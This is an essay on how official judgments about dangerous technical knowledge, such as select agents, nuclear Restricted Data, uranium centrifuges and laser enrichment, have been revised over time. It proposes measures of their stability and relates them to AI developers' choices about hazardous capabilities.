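# How stable are official judgments of which technical knowledge is too dangerous to share?

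## What an official judgment of danger is, and how to measure its stability

Governments restrict the spread of some technical knowledge because officials judge that it would help someone cause serious harm. The knowledge may concern how to design a nuclear weapon, how to handle a lethal bacterium, how to make fast computer chips or where an encryption method is weak. The general term for this problem is an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk from spreading true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm".

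Officials revise these judgments, and the record of those revisions is useful today. AI companies now publish policies naming the capabilities they consider dangerous. Some methods of keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model require the developer to choose that knowledge before training starts, so the developer has to make much the same kind of forecast that a classification officer made in 1946.

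It is debatable whether lessons from one field apply to another. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and set out the usual objection that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Hatz replies that differences can also be instructive, for instance when they explain why a policy that worked for one technology would fail for the other. This is a fair defence of borrowing ideas but a weaker one of borrowing numbers, so any comparison of survival rates across fields needs measures whose weaknesses are known in advance.

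### The forms a judgment takes

A control list is a government's list of items, topics or agents whose possession, export or publication it restricts. The United States keeps one for select agents, the pathogens and toxins that federal law regulates because they could pose a severe threat. The federal health and agriculture departments issued an edition in January 2025 that begins with abrin, a plant poison (HHS and USDA, 2025).

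A control threshold is a number above which an item is restricted. The select agent rules also contain thresholds, called exclusion limits, which allow a laboratory to hold small quantities of certain toxins freely. The health department changed exclusion limits in its December 2024 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review*.

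Officials can also classify a whole subject by default. US law does this for nuclear weapons information through a category called Restricted Data. Under *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), new information that fits the definition counts as classified until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification rules on it.

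The remaining form of official judgment is case-by-case review. In December 2026 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) describes close consultation with the US government on what to disclose and when.

Real systems mix these forms. The select agent rules combine a list with quantity limits and a stricter class, Tier 1, for the agents that worry officials most. Under the nuclear default, the director applies presumptions about particular areas and then considers seven criteria, including how useful the information would be to terrorists and how much public discussion of it would help.

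### How officials change a judgment, and why

The simplest revisions are additions and removals. In the 2024 review of the select agent list, officials removed five agents, including three *Brucella* bacteria (HHS and USDA, *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, 2024). They also declined to add hantaviruses.

An item can also move between tiers, and such moves are easy to miscount. Nuclear officials may move information from Restricted Data to a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information is still classified; the Energy and Defense departments have only agreed that ordinary military secrecy will protect it well enough.

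A new unit of measurement is harder to handle. When officials change how they calculate a computer's speed for export controls, some machines are no longer restricted and others are newly restricted, even though nobody has reconsidered how dangerous they are.

Outright reversals are rarer than loose use of the term suggests. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* uses a strict definition, counting a reversal only if a society's newest guideline advises against a practice that its earlier guideline recommended and no new recommendation has replaced the old one. By the same standard, a judgment about dangerous knowledge is reversed only if officials lift a restriction, or restrict something they once declared safe, without substituting another control.

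Biologists who keep lists of threatened species have thought harder than most about how to record the reasons for a change. When a species changes category in Finland, assessors record the reason with a code. The codes in Laji.fi's *Reasons for change*, a page of the Finnish Red List, distinguish a genuine change in the species' situation from new information, revised criteria, altered taxonomy and mistakes. Only the genuine changes support conclusions about how the species is faring.

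The same sorting works for dangerous knowledge. Sometimes the world has changed. When other countries learn a technique for themselves, secrecy stops protecting anything. One of the nuclear criteria is whether information is so widely known that classifying it "would cast doubt on the credibility of classification programs". Defences can also appear. The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 will matter less as computer systems move to newer standards without them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to complete this move for their own systems in the first half of 2027. Information can also become more dangerous. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, note that this happens when a technique needed to exploit it becomes cheap, and give the synthesis of organisms from published genomes as an example.

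In other cases the danger stayed the same but experts came to understand it better. Lewis and colleagues describe a 2013 report of a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. Its discoverers, with the journal's agreement, withheld the genetic sequence. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium, their tests contradicted the original findings on the sequence and the antitoxins. Scientists, not officials, decided to withhold the sequence, but the case shows how further testing can lower an estimate of danger.

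Priorities also shift. APHIS (2024), the agriculture department's animal and plant health service, justified removing the five select agents by saying that this would make research on vaccines and diagnostics easier. It did not change the recommended biosafety levels for *Brucella*. The stated reason is that the restriction hindered research, which is consistent with the bacteria being exactly as harmful as before.

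A revision does not by itself show that the first judgment was wrong. Some revisions are planned from the start. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the general US rule for national security secrets, an official who classifies information must also set a date or event for its release. The default is ten years and the usual limit is 25, with exceptions for such things as human intelligence sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. A release on schedule is consistent with the official's original forecast. The nuclear rule, however, forbids automatic declassification of Restricted Data, so each release requires a new decision. To show that a judgment was mistaken, one has to show that the danger never existed or that the evidence available at the time already pointed the other way.

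### Three measures

Two ratios and one interval describe most of what a revision history can show.

Retention rate = items on the earlier list that officials still restrict at the later date ÷ all items on the earlier list

Coverage rate = items restricted at the later date that the earlier list already named ÷ all items restricted at the later date

Correction lag = date of the official revision − date of the public evidence that the judgment was wrong or outdated

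A hypothetical list starts with 40 items, and over ten years officials remove 10 and add 20. The later list has 50 items, 30 of them from the original. Retention is therefore 30/40, or 75%, and coverage is 30/50, or 60%. The 10 removed items may have been restricted needlessly, and the 20 added items may be dangers that the first officials missed. Statisticians call these ratios precision and recall when the later list is treated as the truth, which is a generous assumption because that list is only another official judgment.

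Suppose a journal article in the third year showed that one of the ten removed items was harmless, and officials took it off the list in the tenth. The correction lag is seven years. A scheduled expiry has no correction lag because it isn't the correction of an error. An error that officials have not yet corrected has no final lag either, so averaging only the finished corrections makes the system look faster than it is.

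A high retention rate can mean that the judgments were sound or that nobody reviewed them. *Updated recommendations* (Martínez García, McFarlane and colleagues, 2014) followed 1,106 recommendations from nine English clinical guidelines into their next editions. Of these, 783 were carried over without a formal review of the evidence, 94 received small amendments without a review, and 27 were reviewed and left unchanged. If all three groups count as retained, the retention rate is 82%. But the guideline developers reviewed or deleted only 229 recommendations, and the 27 left unchanged are 12% of those. The lower figure probably understates stability, because people look first where new evidence has appeared. Even so, the gap between the two rates is wide enough that a retention rate means little unless we know how many of the judgments were reviewed.

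Some control systems require officials to reconsider their judgments at set intervals. Officials must review the select agent list every two years, a requirement that led to APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review* (2024), and the Energy Department must review its nuclear classification guides at least every five years.

Both ratios require countable items, so they suit the other forms of judgment poorly. An entry reading "computers faster than X" can stay on a list for decades while X rises a hundredfold. Retention is then 100%, even though buyers can freely obtain nearly everything the entry once restricted. For a threshold, it is less misleading to report the number and how far it moved. Case-by-case review often leaves no list, only decisions and their dates.

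Changes in names and units also make editions of a list hard to compare. Conservationists partly solve this by "back-casting", which National Red List, a site on national lists of threatened species, describes as adjusting earlier categories using current information and taxonomy. A study of foresight needs to translate old lists into current names and units, but correcting their judgments with current knowledge would erase the mistakes the study is meant to count.

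### Broad and narrow descriptions

Both rates depend heavily on wording. Suppose the 40 items on the invented list were named hacking techniques, and a rival official had written only the word "cyber". Ten years later, the first official scores 75% and 60%. The rival scores 100% on both, because "cyber" is still on the list and covers almost any later hacking danger, but an engineer could not have used the rival's list to decide what to withhold.

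Actual lists vary in this way. The select agent list includes conotoxins, which are poisons from marine snails, but only short ones containing a specified amino acid sequence. It also includes every species of *Clostridium* that produces botulinum neurotoxin, including any not yet discovered. A broad entry like the second will show better coverage regardless of its drafter's skill.

Narrow descriptions of dangerous research miss hazards that fall just outside them. Lewis and colleagues observe that US policy on dual-use research covered only work that both belonged to one of seven types of experiment and involved an organism from a subset of the select agents. It is easy to imagine hazardous work that doesn't meet both conditions. They also recount how Australian researchers, trying to control mouse populations, added an immune-system gene to mousepox in work published in 2001. The altered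 virus killed vaccinated mice, which raised fears that the same change might help smallpox escape its vaccine. A list of human pathogens would not have helped identify this risk, because the danger lay in the method. The case fits well with Bostrom's distinction between a data hazard, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, and an idea hazard, the general thought that something can be done, since lists are good at naming data hazards.

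Restricted Data is one of the broadest categories. Its definition covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, so it includes nearly all later weapons secrets by definition. The working judgments are much more specific. The rule presumes that six areas are classified and fourteen are open, including basic science and magnetic confinement fusion. Classification guides then tell staff what to do on each topic. A fair measurement of stability uses the most specific level at which someone had to make a yes-or-no decision.

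Outsiders often cannot reach that level. Agencies must limit even unclassified nuclear guides to people with a need to know, because a precise list of dangers shows readers where to look. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for cases where pointing to a potent idea raises the risk even though the idea is already public. The public record therefore leans towards broad categories, which make official judgments look more stable than they are.

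### Two unequal errors

Officials can later lift a restriction on something harmless, but if they release something dangerous, they cannot recall it once it is published. US rules reflect this limit. Under the 2009 order, an agency may reclassify information after an authorised release only if, among other conditions, it can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. The nuclear rule lets the director classify new information in a subject already declassified, unless that information has spread widely in the open literature.

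Release is also easier to bring about than secrecy. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) model a group of N well-meaning people who hold the same information, each of whom publishes it if they estimate that doing so would do good. If p is the chance that any one of them misjudges a harmful publication as beneficial, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the true value of publication is −1 and the errors in their estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. The chance of publication is then about one half with four people and 58% with five.

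The cryptography findings of 2026 have this structure. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that at least three AI companies told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics, and that the administration asked the laboratories to pause. It is unclear whether all of them did. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting access to the research, a choice they can undo later.

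Officials should not necessarily restrict whatever they are unsure about. Lewis and colleagues treat uncertainty as a reason for caution because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. But their botulinum case shows that caution can also do harm. With the sequence withheld, fewer groups could work on countermeasures or discover that the alarm was false, and lifting a restriction does not recover the lost time. American rules take both concerns into account. New nuclear information stays secret while the director considers it, which protects against a hasty release. If significant doubt remains at the end, the director may not classify it, and the 2009 order also resolves doubt against classification. At that point the law accepts some risk for the sake of openness.

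This inequality affects how to interpret the two rates. If officials restrict early and relax later, retention will be low, but the policy may be working as intended, although it delays research. Low coverage is more worrying. Some late additions concern knowledge that did not exist when officials drew up the first list, so they could not have restricted it sooner. If the knowledge was already circulating, a new entry can still control who holds the materials, but it cannot take the knowledge back from people who have read about it.

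## Nuclear information: what was declassified between 1946 and today

The United States began by keeping almost everything about atomic energy secret, so the history of its nuclear secrecy is mainly one of early restrictions loosening. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, classified whatever its staff discovered. *Security Classification of Information*, a history of US practice, counts the attack on Nagasaki as a declassification because it revealed that plutonium could fuel a weapon.

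The next release was the Smyth Report of August 1945, a general account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, ordered special rules for what the report could contain, which Smyth wrote with Richard Tolman, one of Groves's scientific advisers. That November Groves asked Tolman for a policy on the rest of the project's information. According to the Department of Energy's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, Tolman's committee, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, doubted that hiding scientific information could help national security for long, though it expected some areas to stay secret. The committee sorted the project's subjects into three categories, and Groves issued the resulting guide in March 1946.

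Five months later, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which created the category of Restricted Data and a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, the forerunner of today's Energy Department. The commission could release information only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". A second Act in 1954 set the present test, which allows the release of information that can be published "without undue risk". Read literally, the first test ruled out any harm, while the 1954 test lets officials accept a small risk for a good enough reason. The 1954 Act also added weapon design to the definition of Restricted Data.

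### Counting the releases

The fullest record of nuclear declassification since 1946 is the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001), known as RDD-7. It draws on half a century of guides, minutes, letters and press releases, and numbers the decisions by year, so 49-2 is the second decision of 1949. If the highest number in each year is that year's total, officials made 327 decisions by the end of 2000.

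| Period | Actions | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–49 | 7 | 1.8 |
| 1950s | 77 | 7.7 |
| 1960s | 86 | 8.6 |
| 1970s | 60 | 6.0 |
| 1980s | 28 | 2.8 |
| 1990s | 64 | 6.4 |
| 2000 | 5 | 5.0 |

Almost a quarter of the actions date from 1957 to 1962. Officials declassified information about civilian reactors and fusion research in those years, and in 1962 they released the yields of underground explosions so that seismologists could study how to detect secret tests. In the early 1970s they declassified information about abandoned projects, including nuclear-powered aircraft, rockets and ramjets. Few actions date from the 1980s, and none is listed for 1987. Many of the releases of the 1990s concerned past activities, including how much plutonium the country had made and how large its Pacific tests had been.

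The number of declassification actions is a poor guide to how much knowledge was released. One action in 1959 released "all information on controlled fusion", while one in 1998 released some code names for an isotope of plutonium. Officials could also split one subject across several actions. They declassified the fabrication of alloys containing up to 50% plutonium in 1956, raised the limit to 90% in 1958, and released most of what remained in 1959 and 1963. The Department of Energy has published a chart of actions per year and describes a significant increase in 1998. Counting by reference number gives 16 actions in 1994 and 15 in 1998, so the department was probably counting topics instead.

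The compilers also warn that their files may contain declassification actions nobody has found. For decades, news of a declassification usually reached only the classification officers who needed it, so an action's date can be years before the public learned of it. New classifications are also missing, apart from a few included by accident.

The series also ended with its eighth edition, of January 2002, which officials marked for official use only. The Federation of American Scientists, a private group that campaigns for government openness, obtained that edition through a records request, according to its *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002*. The Federation's *Department of Energy Declassification Decisions* lists about 60 decisions from 2003 to 2020, only two of them from after 2018. The list is a selection of memoranda that the department released on request, so the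 total for those years may be higher.

### How the 1948 list fared

RDD-7 also reprints a table of fifteen sensitive substances that is better suited to measurement. It comes from the March 1948 edition of the Tolman guide, which American, British and Canadian officials had met to revise in November 1947. For each substance, the table shows whether reviewers should release or withhold information on subjects such as its basic chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics.

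Officials withheld some or all of the nuclear physics of nine substances, including uranium, plutonium, tritium and graphite. Eleven years later, in 1959, they released all nuclear data except certain measurements on lithium and any weapon-test results that would reveal something significant about the explosions. Apart from such test results, none of the data withheld on the nine substances was still secret. Tolman's committee had correctly doubted that this kind of secrecy would last.

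The technology for manufacturing all fifteen substances was secret in 1948, and officials released it more slowly. In 1956 they released the technology for producing heavy water, which some reactors use. Uranium enrichment is still an exception to the general openness about civilian nuclear fuel.

The 1948 table omitted lithium, which became one of the most important weapon materials of the following decade. Both the 1948 guide and its 1950 successor opened the nuclear properties of every isotope they did not specifically exclude. The blanket definition of Restricted Data still covered lithium's use in weapons. By 1953 officials were also restricting the light isotope, lithium-6, in quantities above 25 grams, and in 1959 they were withholding some of lithium's nuclear data. The reason, which became public later, was that a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen is a fuel for hydrogen bombs.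 Officials released the withheld data in 1961.

This example covers only one substance, and the 1948 drafters had no hydrogen bomb to learn from. Still, the table shows both kinds of error. They withheld a good deal of physics that their successors were willing to publish, and left open some data that their successors wanted to restrict.

### Controlled fusion: from secret to open in four years

Controlled fusion is the attempt to draw power from the joining of light nuclei, the reaction that drives a hydrogen bomb. The American programme was Project Sherwood. RDD-7's introduction says that in 1955 only the government's interest in such a programme and the sites of the work were public. The entries for that year add that the work concerned "the isotopes of hydrogen" and that scientists could describe detectors and components if they did not reveal their purpose.

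In 1957 officials released much of the underlying science. This included the theory of the simple "pinch", in which an electric current squeezes a hot gas with its own magnetic field, and pinch experiments done before May 1956. They also admitted that researchers had produced neutrons from fusion. They held back any heating method that marked "a significant step" towards a working reactor, so more successful research was more likely to stay secret. Later that year they released the design and performance of some devices, including their plasma densities and magnetic fields.

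In 1958 officials cleared a machine called Astron for display at a conference in Geneva. They then declassified the whole project, except for devices with a weapons application. The 1959 action completed the release.

Officials at first kept both fusion bombs and fusion reactors secret because hydrogen isotopes fuse in both. They later classified the research by its use instead of its physics. Research on magnetic machines, which hold a thin gas for a comparatively long time, is of little help in building a weapon. RDD-7 does not record the officials' reasons, so this explanation is an inference, but the treatment of a second approach to fusion supports it.

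That approach, inertial confinement, uses lasers or particle beams to crush a small pellet of fuel, which is much closer to what happens in a bomb. In 1964, five years after the magnetic work became fully open, officials announced that they would classify research on lasers above 100 gigawatts or one kilojoule per pulse. They also declared that any laser experiment that ignited fusion fuel would be Restricted Data, although no one had yet achieved this. These new restrictions appear in a list of declassifications.

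Officials took almost thirty years to declassify most information on inertial confinement fusion, compared with four years for another form of fusion research. They released the basic idea of imploding a pellet with a laser in 1972, then general facts about the targets in 1979, 1988 and 1990. In 1993 they declassified most information on laboratory capsules up to one centimetre across that absorb no more than 10 megajoules. Capsules that imitate specific weapons and most results from classified computer codes remained classified.

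### What is open now, and what has stayed secret

RDD-7 lists fourteen areas as mostly unclassified, though each may have corners that touch on weapons, nuclear materials or naval propulsion:

- basic science, from mathematics to medicine
- magnetic confinement fusion
- civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle, except enrichment
- uranium and thorium ores and source materials
- the use of safety features in weapons
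- the general effects of nuclear explosions
- the ordinary physical and chemical properties of uranium and plutonium
- most fuel reprocessing technology
- the fact, time, place and approximate yield of US tests
- general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear materials
- total government inventories of those materials
- the types of waste that production leaves
- worker safety, public health and environmental matters
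- heavy water production

Officials have declassified far less about weapon design. They have typically released a bare fact and kept secret the numbers, dimensions and materials that would make it useful. In 1951 they declassified the "mere fact" that implosion, the inward crushing of nuclear material, may set off a bomb. In 1972 they confirmed that a fission "primary" triggers the fusion fuel in a hydrogen bomb's "secondary". In 1979, the year the government took *The Progressive* magazine to court, they released one sentence on how energy passes between the two and noted that any elaboration would be classified.

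Some of these declassifications were very narrow, such as those on the amount of plutonium in a bomb. In 1993 officials released a hypothetical amount that would be enough for one device, and in 1994 they released a smaller figure. In 2000 they gave the approximate amount in the Nagasaki bomb, 55 years after it was used. The amounts in all later weapon types, and even the average across US weapons, were still secret in 2001.

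Officials have loosened secrecy about the size of hydrogen bombs by lowering a numerical limit. In 1959 they classified anything that revealed a hydrogen bomb less than 24 inches across. They lowered the limit to 18 inches in 1960, and by 1988 they would acknowledge designs as small as 8 inches.

A weapon design can remain too sensitive to release even when it is decades old. In 2002, the department argued that designs from the 1950s and 1960s still mattered because older weapons are often less sophisticated, and so would be the easiest for a country or group seeking its first bomb to copy. A secret about a current weapon may lose value when the weapon becomes obsolete, but a simple design remains useful to anyone trying to build a first bomb.

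### The openness drive of the 1990s

The end of the Cold War removed part of the original case for secrecy. A consultants' report, the Department of Energy's *Classification Policy Study* (1992), recommended a full review of weapons information to release whatever no longer needed protection. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary publicly backed this effort at a press conference in December 1993. Officials then published the country's total production of weapon-grade plutonium, the yields of dozens of Pacific tests and the historical stockpile figures described below.

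The volume of classified paper was a larger obstacle to declassification than policy was. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) reported that the department held about 280 million classified pages, including copies, ten times the estimate given at O'Leary's press conference. The reviewing committee heard that the department was falling further behind. The National Academies described reviewers working line by line, usually with a second person checking each decision before anyone removed a marking. About 200 people had authority to declassify, up from 130. The relevant documents could therefore remain unavailable for years after a policy change took effect.

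The review the consultants had asked for became the Fundamental Classification Policy Review, the first this broad since Tolman's guide. Its panel published a draft for comment in February 1996 (Department of Energy, 1996). The energy and defence departments then had to agree on the proposals, which the Department of Energy called the largest single group of changes to classification policy in the weapons programme's history. The technical recommendations took effect in 1998, six years after the consultants' study.

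In one of the 1998 releases, officials disclosed that the department had invested substantially in a pure fusion weapon, which would need no fission explosion to set it off, but had produced no credible design. Keeping this secret for years may have been reasonable, since news of a failure can save a rival from repeating it, but it also kept outsiders from learning that one feared weapon was not close to being built.

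### The re-review of released records

Under Executive Order 12958, issued in 1995, agencies were declassifying old national security records in bulk, and some of those files contained nuclear information that reviewers did not recognise. Congress worried that the process was too hasty and required safeguards in defence laws passed in 1998 and 1999. Their purpose, according to a Department of Energy plan (2000), was to prevent the inadvertent release of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data. Examiners also rechecked records already on public shelves at the National Archives.

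The Department of Energy's *Eighth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data*, dated August 2002, covers a review of about 1.5 million further pages. Examiners found 166 documents with 422 pages of classified nuclear information, roughly one page in 3,600. Of those pages, 189 held Restricted Data, including details of early weapon designs and naval reactors. The other 233 held Formerly Restricted Data, such as storage locations and stockpile quantities. All the documents came from the State Department and parts of the Defense Department, and none from the Energy Department or its predecessors.

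Officials withdrew all 166 documents from public access. The documents totaled 10,568 pages, about 25 for each page that contained classified nuclear information. The department continued the searches for years and had produced 25 such reports by May 2007, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Selected Energy Department Documents on Secrecy and Security Policy*.

The earlier releases do not show that the original judgments were unstable. Officials had always regarded this information as secret, and releasing it was a mistake in applying the rule. The markings were wrong in 151 of the 166 documents, so a reviewer often had no warning of what the file contained. A security official can point out that even a very low error rate released real design information, which anyone could have copied before the withdrawal. A historian can reply that the government searched 1.5 million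 pages to find 422.

In 2011 the Department of Energy asked Congress for power to reclassify Restricted Data. Congress later amended the Atomic Energy Act to let officials move information from the less protected category, Formerly Restricted Data, back to Restricted Data. The department's 2018 rule, in the eCFR, implemented this power. The rule also dropped the department's Openness Advisory Panel, which had lapsed in 2006, and an annual report on classification decisions, for which the department had received one request since 1997.

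### The size of the stockpile

The number of US nuclear warheads has switched between secret and public more often than any design secret. It belongs to the Formerly Restricted category, so the energy and defence departments must both agree to release it.

For decades officials only hinted at the size of the US nuclear stockpile, as with "tens of thousands" in 1963. In 1994 they released yearly totals up to 1961, when the stockpile stood at 22,229. They withheld the totals for later years but published how many weapons the country had built and retired. Anyone could therefore estimate the missing totals by starting from the 1961 figure, adding the weapons built each year and subtracting those retired. This gives 31,005 warheads for 1967. The official figure for that year, the all-time peak, is 31,255, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Declassified NNSA report shows a few more weapons in stockpile*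 (2024).

An outsider in 1994 could not have known that the estimate was within 1%. The list of weapons built left out types still in service, so the method is less accurate for more recent years. For the Cold War peak, however, officials had published nearly all the evidence in 1994 but confirmed the total only 16 years later, in 2010.

The Defense Department opposed releasing stockpile information in a December 2000 letter. The Obama administration overcame this resistance in May 2010 and published the stockpile's whole history, including a figure of 5,113 warheads for September 2009, according to InDaily's *US nuclear warhead tally a state secret under Trump* (2019). The last in this series of releases, in March 2018, gave a total of 3,822 warheads, according to SOFREP.

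In April 2019 the Trump administration refused to release the next stockpile figure. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Defense Department had objected to the release and the Energy Department had not. The government gave no public reason. It later refused to release the 2020 figure too, and the Federation protested in *Trump Administration Again Refuses To Disclose Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Size* that the reasons for the earlier releases still held and that any harm from disclosure would be insignificant.

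The Biden administration resumed publishing warhead numbers in October 2021, then turned down requests for the next three years' figures. In July 2024 it changed course again and announced 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* had estimated 3,708, so a well-informed outsider was off by only 40 warheads while the figure was secret.

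A government may have reason to withhold even a number that outsiders can guess. Guidance from 1982 allowed officials to describe trends in the stockpile but kept them secret if a dramatic change resulted from an unplanned event, such as sabotage or a major technical fault. A government that publishes the number every year cannot quietly conceal such a fault, because a missing figure would attract attention. But this reason for secrecy applied equally in 2010 and 2024, when officials published the number. Officials may have assessed the danger differently in between, but the pattern is at least as consistent with successive governments placing different value on openness.

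As of late 2026, no official total for September 2024 or September 2025 appears to be public, so the September 2023 figure is the latest. *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists in July 2026, describes another sign of secrecy. The group had requested the unclassified summary of a study on how plutonium ages, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the warheads, blacked out the whole document.

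## Uranium enrichment and the hydrogen bomb: secrecy imposed on outsiders' work

Most of the information officials declassified after 1946 had come from government laboratories. But Restricted Data, which covers the production of bomb materials as well as weapons, also includes the work of foreigners, private companies and journalists who have never seen a secret document. Officials tried to restrict such work in three well-documented cases: a machine for enriching uranium in 1960, a magazine article in 1979 and a laser process in 2001.

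### The gas centrifuge

A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas at high speed to separate the heavier uranium atoms from the lighter ones that a bomb needs. The Manhattan Project at first favoured this method. According to Wellerstein's *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), the project gave the centrifuge nearly four times as much money in 1941 as gaseous diffusion, the method it later chose. All the centrifuge work went to Jesse Beams's laboratory at the University of Virginia. His machines kept breaking down, and the Army ended its support in January 1944.

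After the war, officials released the general theory of centrifuges. In 1948 they specified that experimental work and detailed designs for uranium must stay secret, according to the Department of Energy's list of declassifications. At some point in the next twelve years, officials partly lifted this restriction. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Gas Centrifuge Method of Isotope Separation* (1960) describes a guide that allowed the release of detailed mechanical designs until it became apparent that someone could use them to produce large quantities of bomb material, the danger officials had identified in 1948.

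The commission did not need another enrichment plant and thought centrifuges could not compete with diffusion on cost. On 5 November 1954 an expert committee recommended a development programme, which the commission never carried out. Four days later an Allied board in occupied West Germany, with American support, blocked the sale of three small centrifuges to Brazil. The American government therefore helped deny another country a machine that its own commission considered hardly worth developing. Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, found no record of the State Department's exact reasons or of the commission's views on the sale.

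Meanwhile Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist whom Soviet forces had captured, was helping to build a centrifuge that ran reliably. The Soviets released him in 1956, and early the next year the commission brought him to Washington for a full briefing. From the summer of 1958 it paid him to rebuild the machine at the University of Virginia, in an unclassified project that ran alongside Beams's classified one. Zippe and his colleagues wrote reports with diagrams and photographs in 1958 and 1959. The commission also licensed a company in New Mexico to import seven centrifuges from Germany for its own studies.

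Alarm grew within the commission at the end of 1959. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reproduces a December memo in which the commission's director of classification warned that an "unfriendly nation" might benefit from Dutch and German progress. In February 1960 a contractor, Union Carbide, estimated that an industrial country such as Sweden could produce bomb-grade uranium in about five years, while a country with little industry would need about eight years and outside help. Commission staff thought that 20 to 30 countries had the necessary skills.

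By April 1960 the commission had stopped declassifying its own centrifuge research, but West Germany had the most advanced programme that American officials knew of, and its scientists were working openly. American officials visited Bonn, The Hague and London in July and sent the three governments a classification guide on 27 July. The Germans worried that secret nuclear research would look like a weapons programme, but they announced in October that they would classify the work. The Dutch followed in early 1961. Meanwhile, someone leaked the talks to a trade newsletter, and on 11 October the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran front-page stories about a cheaper route to the bomb. The governments' attempt to hide the technology had drawn attention to it, an example of the attention hazard that Bostrom describes.

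The correction lag was about two years, counting from the start of Zippe's open project in summer 1958 to the July 1960 guide, or about one year counting from his July 1959 report. Either is quick for a decision that needed the agreement of four governments. Wilhelm Groth, a leading German centrifuge scientist, still told the commission that it was a "bit late". Its chairman, John McCone, admitted to Congress that controlling the secret might be almost impossible but thought it "worth trying". American officials wanted only to restrict later improvements and did not expect to recover what was already public.

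A revised Union Carbide estimate from 1964 suggests that this secrecy could delay a new nuclear power by roughly two or three years. An advanced country would need eight years to build a small plant by itself, but five if it knew something of American progress. A country at a middle stage of development would need nine years by itself, or seven with that knowledge.

In the mid-1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from a Dutch plant, and his organisation later supplied Iran and North Korea. Wellerstein summarises research by R. Scott Kemp, then at Princeton, which found that at least twenty countries had built or acquired centrifuge technology. In a later article Kemp argues that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. If so, secrecy since 1960 has protected better designs, which Khan evidently thought worth stealing, but not the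 basic ability to enrich uranium.

The 1944 decision was reasonable, since the project needed uranium quickly and had another way to get it. But Kemp found that the later improvements relied on engineering solutions that all predated the Manhattan Project. Officials had judged the whole method by the failure of one laboratory's design. They also kept asking whether centrifuges could match diffusion on price, which matters to a country running large plants but not to one that wants only a few bombs.

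The commission's relaxed view is hard to defend for the period after Zippe's briefing in early 1957. The commission missed the danger for almost three years and funded some of the open research itself. But the damage was probably limited, because one of Zippe's former colleagues was reproducing the same machine in Frankfurt, where American secrecy rules did not apply.

### A private laser process

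In 1967 the commission ruled that research on new methods of separating isotopes, the different forms of an element, would remain unclassified until a method had "a reasonable potential for the separation of practical quantities" of nuclear material. All further work on that method would then be secret. In 1972 the commission publicly instructed "any person" who had demonstrated a separation process to report it and receive guidance on classification. Fusion researchers in 1957 could likewise work freely until they succeeded.

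The rule's best-known application involved an Australian company, Silex Systems, which in 1992 began developing SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. It was reputedly cheaper than diffusion or centrifuges. USEC, an American enrichment company, bought rights to the method in 1996, and the American and Australian governments signed a cooperation agreement in May 2000 to prepare for its commercial use in the United States. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) announced on 26 June that parts of the method were now Restricted Data. The Australian government classified the method the same month.

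Under the ordinary rules for national security secrets, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. The Atomic Energy Act has no such limit. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) gave the example of a citizen who thinks of a weapon design and sketches it on a napkin. In theory, the government could claim the right to seize the napkin. Public interest groups had criticised this power, and in 1998 the Department of Energy adopted a rule to limit its use. Only the energy secretary or the deputy secretary can now classify privately generated information, and they must do so in writing and publish a notice. The SILEX notice was the first under this rule.

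Classifying private work was unusual but had happened before. Secrecy News later withdrew a statement that SILEX was the only case. The head of the department's classification office recalled at least one other, involving a similar laser technology. A former head of the office remembered that in the early 1970s officials had treated some of a private company's laser fusion work as classified.

SILEX was classified nine years after its development began and five years after the American purchase. Neither interval is a true correction lag, because the department never said when the process first showed "reasonable potential". The May 2000 agreement suggests that both governments took its commercial prospects seriously at least thirteen months before they restricted it. The owners did not contest the decision, but their consent is little evidence of whether the government could have classified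 the process against their will. A company that hopes to build a nuclear plant needs the government's permission, so it has little reason to fight over secrecy, which may also keep competitors away.

### The hydrogen bomb article

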